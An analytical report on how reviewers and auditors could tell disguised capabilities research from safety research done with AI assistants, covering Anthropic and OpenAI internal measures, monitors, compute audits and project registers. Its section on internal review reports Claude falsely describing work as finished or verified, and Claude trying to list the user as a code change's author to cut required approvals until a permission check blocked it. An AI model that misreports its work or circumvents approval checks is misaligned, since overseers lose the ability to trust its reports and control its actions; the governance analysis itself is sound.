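Perplexity is useful even for tiny models, which could only guess on a difficult science exam. Patel (2026) notes that loss improves predictably with computing power but is only weakly tied to the abilities people care about. Perplexity could reveal a better pretraining method early, but it would miss a disguised project's improvement to reinforcement learning, which starts after perplexity is measured. A capability score is measured on the finished model, so it would be more likely to reflect that improvement.

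The reviewer should choose the test material and run the tests, because a single figure from the team whose work is under review is weak evidence, even if it is accurate. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

Measuring results also helps catch split projects, because the final model contains all the gains however the work was divided. Small gains are hard to detect individually. If a model solves about half of a 500-problem test, chance can easily produce a difference of six percentage points between two versions (assuming their successes are independent). Ten experiments that each added one point would probably all pass review, while a model that combined them would show a clear gain. But the reviewer could not tell from that gain what had improved the model. OpenAI's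 loss record has the same limitation, since it shows a sharp acceleration in 2026 but not which research caused it.

Neither measure is much use when a project produces no new model, as with the induction heads research. A reviewer could ask an engineer to build something with the findings and test it, but that would mean doing the capabilities research to find out whether it was possible.

An idea may also look worthless until someone tries it at a larger scale. Suppose a new training method gives a loss 1% higher than the standard method in a small run. Its loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing, while the standard method's falls by 8%. With 10,000 times the computing, the new method's loss is about 7.5% lower than the standard method's. A reviewer who measured only the small run would record the new method as slightly worse. Running the experiment at several sizes can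 reveal that its loss falls faster, though rates estimated from small runs are uncertain and the extra runs cost money.

Both measures also ignore compute. A method that trains an equally good model with half the compute leaves its capability score and perplexity unchanged. Epoch AI combines capability scores with records of training compute to estimate how much progress came from better software. A reviewer could do the same for a project, and should include the compute used to run the model as well as to train it. Standard tests can still miss what customers value. A capability score built from public tests might have shown a decline for InstructGPT, although contractors greatly preferred its answers.

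A gain in general capability is evidence of what the research did, but only weak evidence that the team was dishonest. If honest projects greatly outnumber disguised ones, most of the flagged teams may well have told the truth. This would be a serious fault if flags were used to punish liars. It matters less if a flag only means that the assistant will not help scale up the method until someone has weighed the gain against the safety benefit, because an unintended gain can speed up AI development as much as a deliberate one.

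That review comes too late for the assistant to withhold the first result, and a team with other engineers or another model can continue without the assistant.

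## When the developer assigns the tasks: AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

If an assistant is restricted, a team at the company that built it is best able to continue without it. The developer can write the task, train the assistant and appoint the reviewer. There is no evidence here that Anthropic or OpenAI has disguised capabilities research as safety research. But both have described their internal use of AI in some detail, so one can ask what an outsider could tell if either of them did.

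### How much research the models do

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the other two cover the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and grouped them into 542 kinds at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did this work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works entirely alone), and none of the work reached 5. Claude counts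 as leading a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had completed each task, and left out tasks whose outcome it could not establish. A second report with the same main title, published in November, estimated that in October agents had completed, unaided, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

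The two companies' percentages are not comparable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the 46% refers to tasks that researchers delegated. If researchers mainly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, agents could succeed at nearly half of those tasks and still do a small share of the research.

Neither percentage separates safety research from capabilities research. OpenAI's September report sorts the agents' work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A robustness experiment goes through the same phases as an experiment to improve a product. Anthropic's scale measures how independently Claude works, whatever the work is for.

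Anthropic did separate safety research in its computing figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%. So even if AI had driven all the safety work, at least half of the compute for AI-driven research went to something else. These shares are a poor measure of effort because safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, as Anthropic cautioned. The 6% also depends on how Anthropic sorted its projects. Reclassifying 2% of the remaining compute as safety work would raise the safety share to almost 8%.

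### Four tasks from inside Anthropic

The system card for Fable 5 describes four sessions in which Anthropic's staff used a nearly finished version of the model. Anthropic sorted its records of internal use into research, research engineering, pure engineering and other work. An AI grader scored each session for value, and the company chose examples near the median in the first three categories. The last two columns here are inferences from its descriptions:

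| Task | Anthropic's category | Field it probably serves | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a model in a new direction | Research | Unclear | The behaviour it changes, and who will use the result |
| Translating safety evaluation prompts into six languages | Research engineering | Safety | Very little |
| Making two search tools optional in a programming product | Pure engineering | Neither; ordinary product work | Very little |
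| Testing four versions of a model on long fiction | Research | Capabilities or product quality | The decision that depends on the scores |

In the steering session, an interpretability researcher wanted to change a model's behaviour with steering vectors, a technique Anthropic had also listed for its hidden safeguards. Claude read the existing code, answered conceptual questions, built a tool to construct the vectors, ran the experiment and reported graded results. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic uses steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, which is clearly safety research. But an engineer could use much the same code to make a model more persistent at difficult programming. The researcher's job suggests that the work was for safety but doesn't prove it. The reviewer could learn more about its purpose from the examples used to define the vectors and the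 instructions for grading the results.

In the last task, which Anthropic calls a "hardened agentic evaluation pipeline", Claude improved a pipeline that tests how well models write long fiction in a user's own style. The improvements included better handling of errors after a crash. Anthropic explains this immediately below the heading, so it hasn't disguised the task. But someone who saw only the heading could easily mistake the task for safety research, since evaluation and robustness are two of that field's main branches.

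These four sessions cannot show how much of Anthropic's research serves either field, because the company chose them as typical examples. They do show that a short description is enough to classify some tasks, such as the translation task. The steering task would remain unclear even if its description were entirely true.

### Why refusals bind a developer less

Customers have to use the model as its developer trained it, but the developer can keep an unrestricted copy and has good reason to. To test how much Mythos 5 could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic gave some of its testers a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. A developer would likewise need an unrestricted copy for comparison to test a safety-only research assistant properly, so it would already have the model that the restriction was meant to withhold.

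Removing safeguards does not always remove every refusal. The helpful-only model still considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. But a developer could train the model further, which most customers could not do, and could also turn off a request classifier. Anthropic's restriction on frontier model development requests was meant for outside users.

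Refusals could still constrain individual employees. Suppose a company reserves part of its computing power for safety research, and a product team that is short of computing power describes its own project as safety work. The company's managers would want to know, and they could give the team only the restricted assistant. They would be in much the same position as a company checking its customers, but with better records. This doesn't work when the managers themselves want the capabilities result.

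### Review by the company's own staff

Internal reviewers can see unpublished code, failed experiments and conversations between researchers. Their main difficulty is how much there is to check. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A second system, which checks completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a person.

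Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring, code review and sandboxing (running agents in a closed environment) as safeguards against misaligned models. These safeguards target dangerous actions by AI agents, but an agent working on a capabilities project disguised as safety research might do nothing unusual, because its manager asked for every step. Anthropic could extend the monitoring to compare projects with their stated aims, but people would have to make many of the final judgements.

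Reviewers also need accurate records, and AI agents sometimes create false ones even when nobody is trying to hide a project. In a sample of 886 internal uses of the new model, Anthropic found 16 in which Claude reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In another case, a code change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it. Claude followed a note in its memory files and tried to record the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check blocked the attempt. Reviewers who rely on author names or Claude's summaries could therefore be misled.

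The conflict of interest is harder to fix than the records. A reviewer who stops a project may delay a product that funds the reviewer's salary, and the managers who want the project may also decide who reviews the next one. Using an AI reviewer does not remove the conflict, because the company trains it and writes its instructions. Internal review is probably good at finding teams that mislead the company, but it gives outsiders much less assurance about the company itself.

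### Outside audit of tasks and computing records

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic says competition makes it difficult to be fully open about its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed regular disclosures that an independent auditor would check. A company would log all its computing work. Each research entry would record its owner, the chips and hours used, the code and data, and links to any AI agents that started the work or were started by it. The company would then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities research and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The links between jobs could help an auditor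 piece together a project that had been split up. Nobody has such a record for outside customers who use several companies' models.

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Lying about the work's purpose is less useful under this definition, because an auditor who knows the work will make models stronger can ignore the stated purpose. But auditors would still have to predict effects, and much honest safety research would count as capabilities research. That might be acceptable under a limit on total capabilities compute, because a useful safety project could still go ahead within the limit. A safety-only research assistant that used the same definition would have to refuse that project.

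Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies "adjust or reframe their activities", and they would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little. But they treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. The estimate Scher reports suggests that many new methods begin with such work, so an audit built on this definition could miss the discovery of a new method. It would be more likely to detect the method when the company scaled it up.

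Auditing compute also requires knowing where all of it is. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% share that their example company uses for non-capabilities research before any slowdown.

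Such errors would matter because moving compute to safety research is meant to slow capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company loses little by committing compute to safety research before it knows which methods will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Auditors can learn much more when a company gives them more access. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR tested it through Anthropic's API and received a little additional information. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. From August to October 2026, according to Globaia, METR examined internal data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October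 2025, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. Outsiders with good access can therefore estimate how fast a company is moving, but they cannot tell from an overall rate whether it has labelled its projects correctly.

Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would monitor measures like those Anthropic published in September, including how it divides compute. They could check how Anthropic arrived at the 6% for safety, provided they can choose which projects to examine and can publish their disagreements.

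### Public registers of projects

A public register would let people outside the company and the audit firm read what each project is for. Dean and Larsen propose a limited version, in which each disclosure includes descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If disguised projects used 5% of that compute, the chance of at least one appearing would be

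1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Readers would then have to recognise the disguised project. If they could recognise one in five, the chance of catching any in a given disclosure would fall to about 26%. Small experiments would rarely appear. A project that used 0.01% of the compute would have about a 0.3% chance of selection in each disclosure, and less than an 8% chance over a year of fortnightly disclosures. Choosing some projects regardless of size would make small ones more likely to appear.

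A complete register would avoid the sampling problem but reveal much more. Competitors could copy a promising idea from its description, so publishing a disguised capabilities project might spread the result that reviewers wanted to contain. A register open only to auditors would reduce this risk, but fewer experts could read it. The main use of either register would be to record the company's stated aim before the work began, so that auditors could later compare that aim with the work, as the judges did in the whaling case.

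False entries also have to carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California law requires and moving the disclosures to a channel with real liability, such as companies' financial reports. Executives would then have a personal reason to find out whether their staff had classified the projects honestly. But liability works best against clear lies, and a company could defend many doubtful classifications as differences of opinion.

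### Keeping the best model out of frontier work

Jeremy Howard's rule would restrict the leading company more directly. Everyone except that company could use its best model for frontier development. This would remove one conflict of interest, because a company could no longer restrict others for safety reasons while keeping the same help for itself.

The rule would not necessarily stop frontier progress. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on a capability index and company B's scores 95. B uses A's model to build one that scores 102. B must now stop using its own model for frontier work, but A can start again. The companies could keep advancing the frontier by taking turns, though perhaps more slowly. The rule would also give companies a reason to hide their strongest models, since nobody can apply it without knowing who leads.

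The leading company would presumably still want to use its model for safety research. If the rule allowed only that kind of AI research, someone would have to check whether the developer described the model's tasks accurately. A ban on using the model for any AI research would be easier to check, but it would take the best available assistant away from the company's safety researchers.

OpenAI defends this use of models by arguing that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that more capable systems could help protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. A developer's staff can also study new models before anyone outside has access to them. OpenAI adds that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that these benefits do not by themselves justify rapid self-improvement. The argument is persuasive for giving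 safety teams the best model, but much weaker for giving it to the teams that build its successor, unless their work is also necessary for safety.

A ban on using one model might also have less effect than its supporters hope. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss and implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

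This was a security measure, and it affected which models researchers trained and tested rather than which assistant they used. A week of computing records also does not show whether the replacement work was equally valuable. Still, OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions will naturally move to other uses. If a company could not use its best model for frontier development, its researchers would probably turn to the second best, which may be only a few months older.
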